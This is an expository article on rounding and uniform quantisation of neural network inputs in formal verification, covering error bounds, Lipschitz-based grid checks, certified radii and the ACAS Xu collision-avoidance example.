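# Rounding and uniform quantisation of neural network inputs in formal verification

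## What a verifier proves, and why network inputs are rounded

Formally verifying a neural network means searching for a mathematical proof that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs tried, and a set of real numbers usually contains infinitely many. In practice, however, a network's inputs are rarely arbitrary real numbers. A camera outputs whole-number brightness levels, a processor stores each value in a fixed number of bits, and some engineers deliberately round the inputs to make a proof feasible. How a verifier treats this rounding determines whether the proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, to that function with a rounding step in front of it, or to the program that runs on the device.

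### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward ReLU network passes a list of numbers x through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), to every entry z of the result. The last layer commonly omits the ReLU. The output is a list of scores, one for each class or possible action, and the network's decision is the class or action with the highest score. The weights and biases are set during training and stay fixed during verification. The letter f denotes the original network, which maps unrounded inputs to scores.

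A network with one input, three ReLUs and one output is enough to show the shape of such functions:

f(x) = max(0, x − 0.4) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)

Its graph is flat at 0 except between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, where it rises in a straight line to 0.1 at x = 0.5 and falls in a straight line back to 0. Larger networks also consist of linear pieces, but in more dimensions. A new piece can begin wherever a ReLU switches between passing its input on and returning 0.

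A specification is a statement of the form "for every x with P(x), R(f(x))", in the notation of *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021). P selects the inputs, and R specifies which outputs f(x) are acceptable. The most common example is robustness. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) defines a classifier as robust at an input x if every x′ within distance ε of x receives the same class as x. This holds whenever the margin, the gap between the score of the chosen class and the next best score, stays positive for all those x′.

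Specifications for control come from knowledge of the task rather than from a particular data point. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, networks give steering advice to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes near. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites ACAS Xu's Property 3 as an example. Under this property, the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Here P is a set of intervals on five measurements (distance, two angles, two speeds) and R is a constraint on the five scores.

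### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates R, so one counterexample refutes the specification. Many tools work on the negated problem. Their input file states the conditions a counterexample must meet, and the tool proves the specification by showing that no input meets them.

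A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved, and complete if it can prove every true one. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but would prove nothing. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) describe a program that searches for counterexamples by trial and returns "true" when it finds none. This program is complete, because a true specification has no counterexamples, but it is unsound, because the search can miss one. Some definitions of completeness also require the verifier to terminate. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), for example, a complete verifier must produce a proof or a counterexample for any network after finitely many steps.

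The main families of method differ in how they handle the ReLUs.

- SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") translate the network and the negated specification into a logical formula over numbers and search for values that satisfy it.
- Mixed-integer solvers write the network as linear inequalities, with a variable that is 0 or 1 for the state of each ReLU.
- Bound propagation starts from lower and upper bounds on the inputs and computes bounds on each layer in turn until it has bounds on the scores.
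- Abstract interpretation encloses all values that a layer can produce in a simple geometric shape, such as a box, and works out an enclosing shape for the next layer.

*When to Trust AI* (2023) classes SMT and mixed-integer solvers as both sound and complete because they encode the network exactly. An enclosure generally contains points that the network never produces. If the whole enclosure satisfies R, the specification is true. If part of it does not, that part may contain only points that the network never produces, so the verifier has to return "unknown" or try again with a tighter shape. The usual way to try again is branch and bound, which splits the inputs or the ReLU states into cases until quickly computed bounds settle each one.

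Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the leading tools run linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, which shows how much weight the field puts on soundness.

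### Why most proofs are about real numbers

Most of these tools treat f as a function over the real numbers, although no computer evaluates it that way. They do so partly out of habit, since machine learning defines networks over the reals, and partly because the reals make one step of the search efficient. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a linear function, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear programme, a system of linear inequalities that a solver can decide in polynomial time. The whole problem is harder because there are so many possible patterns of states. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, recount the argument that it is NP-complete, meaning that a solver can check a guessed pattern quickly but nobody knows a method that always finds the right one quickly.

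Rounding in finite-precision arithmetic turns the linear parts of a network into step functions. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) explain that this makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient, and that methods that follow floating-point arithmetic exactly are also extremely inefficient. Researchers therefore concentrated on the idealised real-valued network and assumed that the 32-bit version behaves almost identically.

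A more practical obstacle is that verifiers read networks from files in the ONNX exchange format. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that these files leave out implementation details that affect the result, such as the order of additions. In double precision, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. To follow the real computation, a verifier would need these details as well as the ONNX file.

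### Where rounded inputs come from

The first source of rounding is the measurement and the file that stores it. An ordinary digital image has one of 256 brightness levels for each pixel and colour channel, and software usually rescales each level to k/255, where k is a whole number from 0 to 255. The point x = 0.5 is not among these values, so a counterexample that needs it cannot come from such a file. Some data does not lie on a grid like this, including the entries of HIGGS, a table of particle-physics data that Murray also uses.

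Number formats round all data a second time, including HIGGS. Manino and colleagues report that 32-bit floating point is the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, while specialised chips tend to use 16-bit and even 8-bit types. Floating-point values lie close together near zero and further apart at larger magnitudes. Fixed-point arithmetic uses integers to represent multiples of a fixed fraction, so its values are evenly spaced. With 8 bits, 4 of them for the fractional part, it can represent the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375. In either format, a program can receive only inputs that the format can represent. But 32-bit floats have so many values, with such small gaps between them, that a verifier gains little from taking the gaps into account.

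In control problems the grid may come from the training data. Engineers computed the collision-avoidance policy behind ACAS Xu by dynamic programming and stored the results in a lookup table. Dynamic programming calculates the value of each action at a finite list of states. Because the table took up gigabytes, they then trained small networks to reproduce it. The rounded values here are the states in the table. A sensor in flight can report a distance or an angle between two entries, and the network then outputs scores that are not in the table.

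Finally, a designer can add the rounding. Jia and Rinard put an extra layer in front of a trained network f that replaces each incoming measurement with a nearby value from a finite list. This layer is an input quantiser, a function q that maps each input to a member of a discrete set. The most common kind rounds to the nearest allowed value, and in uniform quantisation the allowed values are equally spaced. The combination f(q(x)) is called the input-quantised network. It is easier to verify because f receives only finitely many different inputs, and in some applications a computer can run f on all of them.

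In practice, these sources differ in whether the rounding already happens. The values in an image file are rounded before verification, and a proof can be written with or without using that fact. Adding a rounding layer changes the system, so an aircraft with the layer can receive different advice from one without it. A proof that relies on the layer is therefore useful only if the layer is installed on the aircraft in service.

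### Rounding the input and rounding the network

In machine learning, "quantisation" usually means storing a network's weights in few bits, and often also rounding the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. This is done to make the network smaller and faster, rather than to make proofs easier. In the fixed-point version that Henzinger and colleagues describe, each layer computes its weighted sum, rounds the result to a few bits, and clamps it to the permitted range before passing it on.

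An input quantiser q acts once, before the first layer of the network f, and leaves the weights unchanged. If q rounds to the nearest grid point (a value that q can return), then q(g) = g for every grid point g, so f(q(g)) = f(g). Rounding the weights generally changes the output everywhere, including at grid points. Rounding the activations adds a new error at each layer, which later layers can enlarge or cancel.

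Papers on "quantised networks" can therefore be about different things. Even within weight and activation rounding, Alsmann and colleagues distinguish networks whose stored weights already belong to a finite-width arithmetic from networks with exact rational weights that are later evaluated in such an arithmetic. When an ordinary 32-bit network receives an 8-bit image, the inputs are rounded but the weights have their usual precision. When an 8-bit chip processes the same image, the inputs, weights and activations are all rounded.

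### Three claims that need separate proofs

A proof about f shows that f(x) is acceptable for every real x that satisfies P. A proof about f(q(x)) also covers every such x, but it concerns the score that f assigns to the rounded value q(x). The tent-shaped network shows that neither result implies the other.

Rounding inputs can remove a counterexample or create one. The specification "for every x between 0 and 1, the output is at most 0.05" is false for f, because x = 0.5 gives 0.1. If q rounds to the nearest whole number, f receives only the grid points 0 and 1, where its output is 0, so the specification is true for f(q(x)). The specification "for every x between 0 and 0.4, the output is at most 0.05" is true for f, because the tent begins at 0.4. But if q rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.5, it sends 0.3 to 0.5, which is outside the range that P allows. The output there is 0.1, so the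 specification is false for f(q(x)).

A proof about the program that runs must also cover the arithmetic inside the network. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, a larger input always gives a larger output. This fails in 32-bit floating point, where 15 gives 0.9375 but an input larger by about 0.000003 gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994.

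Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not close this gap. Szász and colleagues stress that even an error-free computation about f proves something only about f. Restricting the inputs to a grid is not enough either. Murray took three image classifiers and, for each test image that a real-arithmetic method had certified as robust, searched the nearby 8-bit images for one that the 32-bit program classified differently. He found none, which is reassuring but not a proof, since the search was incomplete. He then gave the network for handwritten digits very large biases that nearly cancel in real arithmetic but magnify rounding errors in floating point. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and 9,549 of the 10,000 test images still received certificates. The search now found counterexamples for 24 of those images, and both images in every pair had ordinary 8-bit pixels. He altered the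 network deliberately, as an attacker would, so the result is little evidence of how often the problem occurs by accident, but it shows that rounded inputs do not guarantee a safe program.

Current standards have begun to make the distinction explicit. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification language in which every input and output has a declared number type. With "float32", the query is about the network in that format. With "real", the verifier may treat the network as a function over the reals, on the understanding that the answer may be wrong for the executed program.

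The competition checked counterexamples by running the network on them, but it had no comparable check for proofs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers ran every submitted counterexample through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and required its input to satisfy P exactly. A counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if its computed output also violated the specification exactly. For many of the tools, a proof, reported as "true", remains a theorem about real numbers.

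## The general form of a rounding operator and the error it can cause

An input quantiser works in two stages. The encoder finds the cell that contains the input and keeps only the cell's index. The decoder then turns the index into a fixed value, the grid point. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, define a quantiser on the real line in the same way, as a set of cells with one value for each cell. The cells must cover the whole line without overlapping, so every input has exactly one grid point, which need not lie in the middle of its cell.

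For uniform quantisation, one formula covers both stages. For the i-th input of a network it reads

q_i(x_i) = s_i · round((x_i − b_i)/s_i) + b_i

where s_i is the step, b_i is an offset that fixes the position of the grid, and "round" returns the nearest whole number. That whole number is the index, and multiplying by s_i and adding b_i turns it back into a value on the scale of the input. Jia and Rinard use this form for the angles in their aircraft networks, where 41 evenly spaced values from −π to π have a step of 2π/40, or about 0.157, and an offset of −π. Each input can have its own step and offset.

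Papers about low-precision hardware often use a "zero point" z instead of the offset b. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes an encoder that computes round(x/s) + z and clamps the result to the available whole numbers, and a decoder that subtracts z and multiplies by s. Inside the clamping range z cancels, so it changes the stored codes but, unlike b, does not move the grid points away from multiples of s.

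Moving the grid can change what a proof establishes. Consider a network with one input,

f(x) = ReLU(40x − 9) − 2·ReLU(40x − 10) + ReLU(40x − 11)

and the specification that f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. The output is 0 up to x = 0.225, climbs with slope 40 to a peak of 1 at x = 0.25, falls back to 0 at x = 0.275 and stays there. The specification is false, because every x strictly between 0.2375 and 0.2625 gives an output above 0.5.

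Suppose q rounds to multiples of 0.1, so that s = 0.1 and b = 0. The peak lies between the grid points 0.2 and 0.3. The output is 0 at all eleven grid points from 0 to 1, so the specification is true for f(q(x)) but false for f. If the offset is 0.05 instead, 0.25 becomes a grid point and the specification is false for both.

### Common quantisers and their worst-case errors

The table gives the largest possible distance between an input x and its grid point for each common quantiser. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

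| Quantiser | q(x) | Largest input error |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to d decimals | round(10ᵈ·x)/10ᵈ | half of 10⁻ᵈ |
| Floor | s·⌊x/s⌋ | anything below s, always downwards |
| Floor with midpoint reconstruction | s·(⌊x/s⌋ + 1/2) | s/2 |
| Fixed point with m fractional bits and clamping | round(2ᵐ·x)/2ᵐ, clamped to the range | half of 2⁻ᵐ inside the range, no limit outside |
| Floating point with p fraction bits | nearest number of the form ±(1 + k/2ᵖ)·2ᴱ | magnitude of x divided by 2ᵖ⁺¹, except near zero and beyond the largest value |
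| Nonuniform nearest neighbour | the closest value on a finite list | half the widest gap inside the list, no limit beyond its ends |

When q rounds to the nearest grid point, (x − b)/s is at most 1/2 away from the nearest whole number, and multiplying by s gives |q(x) − x| ≤ s/2. Rounding to d decimals is the case s = 10⁻ᵈ and b = 0.

The two floor quantisers have the same cells and encoder. They differ only in the decoder, which returns the lower end of the cell for plain floor and the middle for the other. Using the middle halves the worst error, but zero is then no longer a grid point, so an input of exactly 0 reaches the network as s/2. For plain floor, s replaces s/2 in all the bounds that follow.

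Fixed-point arithmetic needs a rule for inputs outside its range as well as a rule for rounding, so Alsmann and colleagues define such an arithmetic by a set of numbers, a rounding mode and an overflow mode. If the overflow mode is saturation, the 8-bit format with a step of 1/16 turns an input of 20 into 7.9375, its largest value, which is an error of more than 12. An input of 2,000 also becomes 7.9375. If the mode is wrap-around, an input of 8 becomes −8. Neither mode has an error bound in terms of s, so a proof that relies on s/2 needs a condition P that keeps every input inside the range.

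If P restricts the original input to the clamping range, clamping cannot increase the rounding error. Clamping a number to an interval never moves it further from a point already in that interval, as *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) notes in a proof about noisy, rounded weights. So if rounding takes a value outside the range, clamping brings it closer to the original input.

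In the 32-bit floating-point format, p is 23, so the step is about 0.00000012 just above 1 and about 0.004 at 56,000, the largest distance in Jia and Rinard's lookup table. A 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits has a step of 32 at that distance, which might well matter to a controller. The relative bound fails near zero. In the 8-bit toy format used in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022), the smallest values, called subnormal numbers, are spaced 0.015625 apart, so an input of 0.005 rounds to 0, a relative error of 100%.

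The last row of the table applies to Jia and Rinard's rounding of distance, because their lookup table holds 32 unevenly spaced distances. Half the widest gap between neighbouring distances is a safe bound on the rounding error for the whole list. For a particular input, half the gap around it is also a safe bound and is often much smaller.

### Several inputs, and the trouble with average errors

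With n inputs, the size of the error depends on the norm. In the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any single input, the error is at most s/2 for any n. In the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, the error is at most √(n·s²/4) = s√n/2. The error reaches this bound when every coordinate lies halfway between grid points, at a corner of the cell. If the steps differ between inputs, the Euclidean bound is ½√(s₁² + … + sₙ²).

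Voráček and Hein apply the Euclidean bound to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with 3,072 numbers each. A step of 1/1000 gives an error of at most √3072/2000, or about 0.028. (The paper prints 0.055, which is twice the value of its own formula.)

Engineers in signal processing usually describe rounding error by its variance. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, the average of its square is s²/12, and its root-mean-square size is s/√12, about 0.29s. Gray and Neuhoff trace the formula to work on digital telephony in 1948 and, in a disguised form, to a paper by Sheppard in 1898. The formula is an approximation, and they list its assumptions: small cells, an input probability density that is nearly constant across each cell, and saturation rare enough to ignore.

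A verifier cannot use s/√12 as a bound even when all of these assumptions hold, because about 42% of inputs have a larger error under the uniform model. A specification must hold for every x that satisfies P, whatever its probability, including the corners of cells that random data would almost never hit. The error also depends on the signal, as Gray and Neuhoff point out, so it is not really noise, and someone who can choose the input can choose the error. Adding suitable random noise before rounding, called dither, can make the uniform model exact, but the result still describes only averages.

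For the example network with s = 0.1, the average gap between f(x) and f(q(x)) over all x from 0 to 1 is only 0.025, but the gap at x = 0.25 is 1.

### Ties and jumps at cell boundaries

An input exactly halfway between two grid points is equally near to both, so a quantiser needs a rule for choosing one. Debbas and colleagues round ties to the even whole number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. Other programs round ties up, or away from zero. The rule does not affect the error bound, because both candidates are s/2 away, but it determines which grid point the network receives. A proof about f(q(x)) therefore has to use the deployed program's rule or allow for both candidates.

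Double precision cannot represent 2.675 exactly and stores a number slightly below it. Correctly rounding the stored number to two decimals gives 2.67 under every tie rule, while rounding 2.675 on paper with ties going up gives 2.68. Allowing for both candidates near a boundary as well as on it removes the need to reason about such cases.

Two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary round to values a full step apart, however close together the inputs are. With s = 0.1, the inputs 0.249999 and 0.250001 become 0.2 and 0.3. In general |q(x) − q(y)| ≤ |x − y| + s, and the extra s does not shrink as x approaches y. The quantiser is therefore not continuous and has no Lipschitz constant.

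The input-quantised network usually has none either. If the example network receives inputs rounded to multiples of 0.025, then x = 0.23749 becomes 0.225 and gives an output of 0, while x = 0.23751 becomes 0.25 and gives 1. Without rounding, f changes by only 0.0008 between the same two inputs. A small sensor error, or a floating-point error before the quantiser, can thus have a large effect if it moves an input across a rounding boundary. Voráček and Hein estimate that this happens to about one in a million values when numerical errors are around 10⁻⁸ and a program then rounds at a scale of 10⁻². An image has thousands of values, so it is much more likely to be affected than a single value.

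### Which grid points a proof has to cover

For f(q(x)), the specification "for every x with P(x), R(f(q(x)))" concerns only finitely many network runs whenever q has finitely many grid points. Jia and Rinard define the set to check as

S_P = {q(x) : P(x)}

that is, all grid points that some permitted input rounds to. The specification is true for f(q(x)) exactly when f(g) satisfies R for every g in S_P. If the runs reproduce the deployed computation, this check is both sound and complete for the input-quantised network.

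A grid point g belongs to S_P when its cell contains at least one input that satisfies P, even if g itself does not satisfy P. Taking only the grid points that satisfy P can therefore miss part of S_P. Jia and Rinard's test specification contains two such cases. In one, it restricts the angle to the intruder to values between −0.4 and −0.14. The angle grid has a step of about 0.157, and the boundary between the cells of the neighbouring points −0.314 and −0.471 lies at about −0.393. Permitted angles from −0.4 to −0.393 therefore round to −0.471, which is outside the permitted interval.

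In the other case, the specification restricts the intruder's heading to values between −3.141592 and −3.131592, all of which round to −π. But −π is −3.14159265…, just below the lower limit, so no grid point satisfies P. A program that selected grid points by testing P on them directly would have nothing to check and would report the specification as proved, whatever the network did.

When P is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, S_P is easy to compute. Rounding never reverses the order of two values, so the grid points for each input run from its rounded lower limit to its rounded upper limit, and S_P contains all their combinations. For other shapes, a verifier can widen P by s/2 in every direction and check all grid points in the wider region. These may include points that no permitted input rounds to, so the check is still sound but no longer complete.

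With the same widening, a proof about f also applies to f(q(x)). If f satisfies R on all real inputs within s/2 of P, the specification also holds for the input-quantised network, because those inputs include every g in S_P. The widening is unnecessary when the limits of the box are grid points, as with the interval from 0 to 1 and s = 0.1, because rounding then never moves an input outside P.

A grid point inside P that violates R is a counterexample for both f(x) and f(q(x)), since q leaves grid points unchanged. A violating grid point in S_P but outside P is a counterexample only for f(q(x)).

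### How far an output value can move

Going from grid points to the inputs between them requires some knowledge of f. The usual choice is a Lipschitz constant L, for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region of interest. Putting y = q(x) gives

|f(x) − f(q(x))| ≤ L·s/2

if the distance is in the maximum norm, and L·s√n/2 if it is Euclidean. The specification f(x) ≤ 0.5 then follows for every real x in the region if f(g) + L·s/2 ≤ 0.5 at every grid point g.

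*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses a check of this kind to prove that nearby trajectories of a dynamical system converge. The check must show that a function h is at most 0 everywhere, and it passes if h is at most −L·τ at every grid point, where τ is the largest distance from any input to its nearest grid point. Preciado rounds every computed bound in the unfavourable direction, so floating-point error can make the check fail but cannot make it pass wrongly.

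The example network has L = 40, the slope of its steepest pieces. With s = 0.1, the network outputs 0 at every grid point, but L·s/2 is 2, so the check fails and does not prove the false specification. Even with outputs of 0 at every grid point, the check can succeed only when 40·s/2 ≤ 0.5, which requires s ≤ 0.025. The multiples of 0.025 include 0.25, where the network outputs 1, so the check on that grid returns a counterexample.

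A grid with this step can miss the violation. If the offset is 0.0125, the grid points next to the peak are 0.2375 and 0.2625. The output at both is 0.5, so all the grid points satisfy the specification. The check still does not pass, because the output plus the added term, 0.5 + 0.5, is above the limit, and the verifier returns "unknown". Without the added term, the verifier would report a false proof despite the fine grid.

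The check can also fail on true specifications. The statement f(x) ≤ 1.5 is true for all x from 0 to 1, with 0.5 to spare. On multiples of 0.05 the largest grid value is 1 and L·s/2 is also 1, so the check fails. On multiples of 0.025 it compares 1 + 0.5 with 1.5 and passes. Preciado derives how many grid points are enough in general. For a region of width 2B in each of n inputs and a slack σ (the distance between the true worst value and the limit), it suffices to have

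N ≥ 1 + B√n·L/σ

grid points along each input, or Nⁿ in total. For the example this gives 41 points. A network with five inputs, the same Euclidean L and the same slack needs 91 points along each input, which makes more than six billion.

When the slack is zero, the formula gives no finite number. In the example, f(x) ≤ 1 is true, but no grid that contains 0.25 can prove it in this way, because the output there is already 1 and the check adds a positive amount to it. The grid with the offset of 0.0125 does prove it, since the check compares 0.5 + 0.5 with 1, but an engineer could not count on this because it depends on where the grid happens to lie.

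All of this depends on L being a true upper bound, which an estimate from samples cannot guarantee. For example, the 11 outputs on the grid with s = 0.1 are all 0, which suggests a slope of 0, but with L = 0 the check would accept the false specification. Preciado therefore calculates L from the formula of the function he checks.

For neural networks, multiplying bounds on the separate layers is safe and takes little computation. In the example, the bounds are 40 for the first layer and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the second, so their product is 160, four times the true constant. The step then has to shrink to 0.00625, which requires 161 points instead of 41. The bounds are far looser for deep networks. Voráček and Hein report layer-by-layer bounds between about 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰ for image classifiers with 50 and 110 layers, which makes L·s/2 useless for any step a computer could handle.

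L is hard to compute exactly. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces a hard satisfiability problem to determining how large the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is, although it also finds a class of networks for which the calculation is tractable. An alternative is to design the network so that L is small. Manino and colleagues use networks with L = 1 in the Euclidean norm and inputs between −1.6 and −1.4. That region is a single cell of a grid with step 0.2, so every output is within 0.1√k of the output at the centre, where k is the number of inputs. For four inputs, this distance is at most 0.2.

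The choice of norm can matter as much as how tight L is. For a function that returns the first of 3,072 inputs, L is 1 in both norms. The maximum norm gives an output error of s/2, which is exact, and the Euclidean norm gives s√3072/2, about 55 times as much. Preciado mentions an alternative to the Euclidean bound that he uses in his baseline experiments, which is to bound the slope in each input k separately by D_k. The output error is then at most D₁s₁/2 + … + Dₙsₙ/2, which is never worse than the Euclidean bound computed from the same numbers.

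### When a decision extends to the whole cell

Classifiers and controllers usually have to get a decision right rather than a score. Suppose f chooses class c at the grid point g. Let m(x) be the margin of class c at x, counted as negative where another class scores higher. If K is a Lipschitz constant for m in the maximum norm, then every x in the cell of g satisfies

m(x) ≥ m(g) − K·s/2

and the decision extends to the whole cell whenever m(g) > K·s/2.

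If each score has Lipschitz constant L, K can be as large as 2L, because the margin is the difference of two scores and one may fall as fast as the other rises. Calculating K directly from the score differences often gives a smaller value. Suppose a controller chooses between action A, whose score is always 0.5, and action B, whose score is the example function f(x). Each score changes by at most 40 per unit of input, so 2L is 80, but K is only 40 because A's score never changes.

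With s = 0.1, action A wins at every grid point from 0 to 1 with a margin of 0.5. The condition requires a margin greater than 40·0.1/2 = 2, so the decision does not extend to any cell. This is correct for the cells around 0.2 and 0.3, because B wins near x = 0.25, but it is unnecessarily strict for the other nine cells, where f is flat. A verifier that calculates K separately for each cell gets K = 0 in those nine and verifies them immediately, leaving only two cells to divide further.

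### What rounding takes from a certified radius

Some verifiers return a certified radius instead of checking a fixed region. Suppose such a verifier runs on the rounded input q(x) and proves that f makes the same decision for every real input within distance r of q(x), in the maximum norm. But the user wants a guarantee around the unrounded measurement x.

For the original network, the loss is half a step. If x′ is within r − s/2 of x, then its distance from q(x) is at most (r − s/2) + s/2 = r, so f makes the proved decision at x′. For the input-quantised network, x′ also goes through the quantiser, which can move it by another half step:

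‖q(x′) − q(x)‖ ≤ ‖q(x′) − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − q(x)‖ ≤ s/2 + ‖x′ − x‖ + s/2

In the maximum norm, the distance between q(x) and q(x′) is at most r when x′ is within r − s of x. So if f is robust within radius r of q(x), then f is robust within r − s/2 of x, and f(q(·)) is robust within r − s of x, provided that these radii are positive. In the Euclidean norm, the radius shrinks by s√n/2 for f and by s√n for f(q(·)).

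The distance from x to q(x) is at most half a step, but if x is known, the actual distance can be subtracted from the certified radius instead. For inputs that do not come from a grid, Voráček and Hein propose rounding the input first, certifying the rounded point, and subtracting the distance between the two. If x is already a grid point, as with a stored image, f keeps the full radius r and f(q(·)) loses only half a step.

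On a uniform grid, the radius for f(q(·)) can be taken as k·s, which is always larger than r − s, where k is the number of whole steps that fit into r. An input x′ that rounds to a point more than k steps from q(x) in some coordinate is at least (k + 1/2)·s from q(x), and hence at least k·s from x. The decision is therefore safe for every x′ closer to x than k·s.

The controller with actions A and B selects A for every real input within 0.13 of the grid point 0.1. With s = 0.1, the measurement x = 0.14 rounds to that point. The general rule gives f a radius of 0.08 around 0.14, and subtracting the actual rounding distance of 0.04 instead of the maximum of 0.05 raises the radius to 0.09. For f(q(·)), the simple rule gives 0.03 and counting whole steps gives 0.1. The true radius for f(q(·)) is unlimited because the controller selects A at every multiple of 0.1, but only checking the grid points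 themselves can establish that.

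## Aircraft collision avoidance: running the network on every rounded input

When a network has few inputs and the grid is coarse, a verifier can run the network at every grid point, without needing a Lipschitz constant or a certified radius. Jia and Rinard did this for networks modelled on ACAS Xu. A complete run took less than a second, while verifiers that analyse the layers of such networks can take minutes or hours. The proof applies to f(q(x)), so its practical value depends on whether an aircraft can fly safely on rounded measurements.

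### The system and its lookup table

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft, called the intruder. The version for large manned aircraft tells the pilot to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu gives turning advice to the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft. The turning logic has five possible outputs, called advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second and a strong turn by 3° per second.

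Seven quantities determine the advisory, as Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Five describe the encounter seen from above: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The sixth is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the seventh is the previous advisory.

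For each advisory a and each state s on a grid of these quantities, dynamic programming computes a score Q(s, a). Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the procedure for HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by an early version of ACAS Xu. All scores start at zero, and the computer repeatedly applies the update

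Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next advisories a′. The reward R penalises near collisions, alerts and reversals of direction. T is the probability that advisory a leads from s to s′ within one second, and the discount factor γ makes the scores converge. The best advisory in a state is the one with the highest score.

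The full score table for ACAS Xu takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers remove states in regions where the scores vary smoothly, which shrinks the table by a factor of 180 and leaves 120 million states with five scores each. The smaller table still takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. When a measured state falls between entries, the system can use the nearest one, so the table itself works on rounded inputs.

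Julian and colleagues replaced the table with one network of about 600,000 parameters, which fits into 2.4 megabytes. They trained it with a heavier penalty for errors that could change which advisory ranked first. Developers later divided the task among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers.

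### Property φ9

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested the 45 networks against ten properties. The ninth, φ9, covers situations in which the previous advisory was "weak right" and five seconds remain until vertical separation is lost. The intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, 8° to 23° to the right of straight ahead, and flying almost exactly in the opposite direction. The aircraft itself flies at 100 to 150 feet per second, and the intruder at no more than 150. In all such situations the network must switch to "strong left".

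Reluplex, an SMT solver with special rules for ReLUs, took almost 28 hours (99,634 seconds) to prove φ9 for the one network to which the property applies. Reluplex timed out on φ7, which covers a much larger set of inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks, because a correct advisory at one moment does not guarantee a safe encounter.

### A rounding layer in front of a trained network

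Jia and Rinard choose q so that every state in the table is a grid point. The rounding layer leaves those states unchanged, so the network needs no retraining and reproduces the table as accurately as before. For an input between those states, f(q(x)) returns the network's scores for the nearest one.

A program can verify a single specification by running f on the grid points in S_P. It can also run f on the whole grid once, store the outputs, and check any number of specifications against them.

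Katz and colleagues criticised an earlier discretisation method, which checked a finite set of points, because irregularities in the network could go undetected between those points. This objection no longer applies once the rounding layer is in place, because f never receives an input between the points and an irregularity there cannot affect the advisory.

The grid for one network has 32 distances, 41 angles to the intruder, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each aircraft. This gives

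32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states.

f(q(x)) can produce only 860,672 different lists of scores, so it amounts to a compressed table. Storing the table uncompressed, with five 32-bit scores per state, would take about 17 megabytes. The larger of Jia and Rinard's two networks has about 62,000 parameters, which take about 0.25 megabytes. The network still saves much memory, but with rounded inputs it no longer interpolates between the table's states.

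### The experiment

Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original ACAS Xu table because its owners were not allowed to release the training data. They generated their own table with HorizontalCAS, which they modified to accept four values for each speed because it fixes the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. They chose property φ9 partly because many verifiers take longest on it and partly because the other properties go beyond the ranges of their table. Property φ1, for example, requires an own speed of at least 1,145, but the highest own speed in their table is 200.

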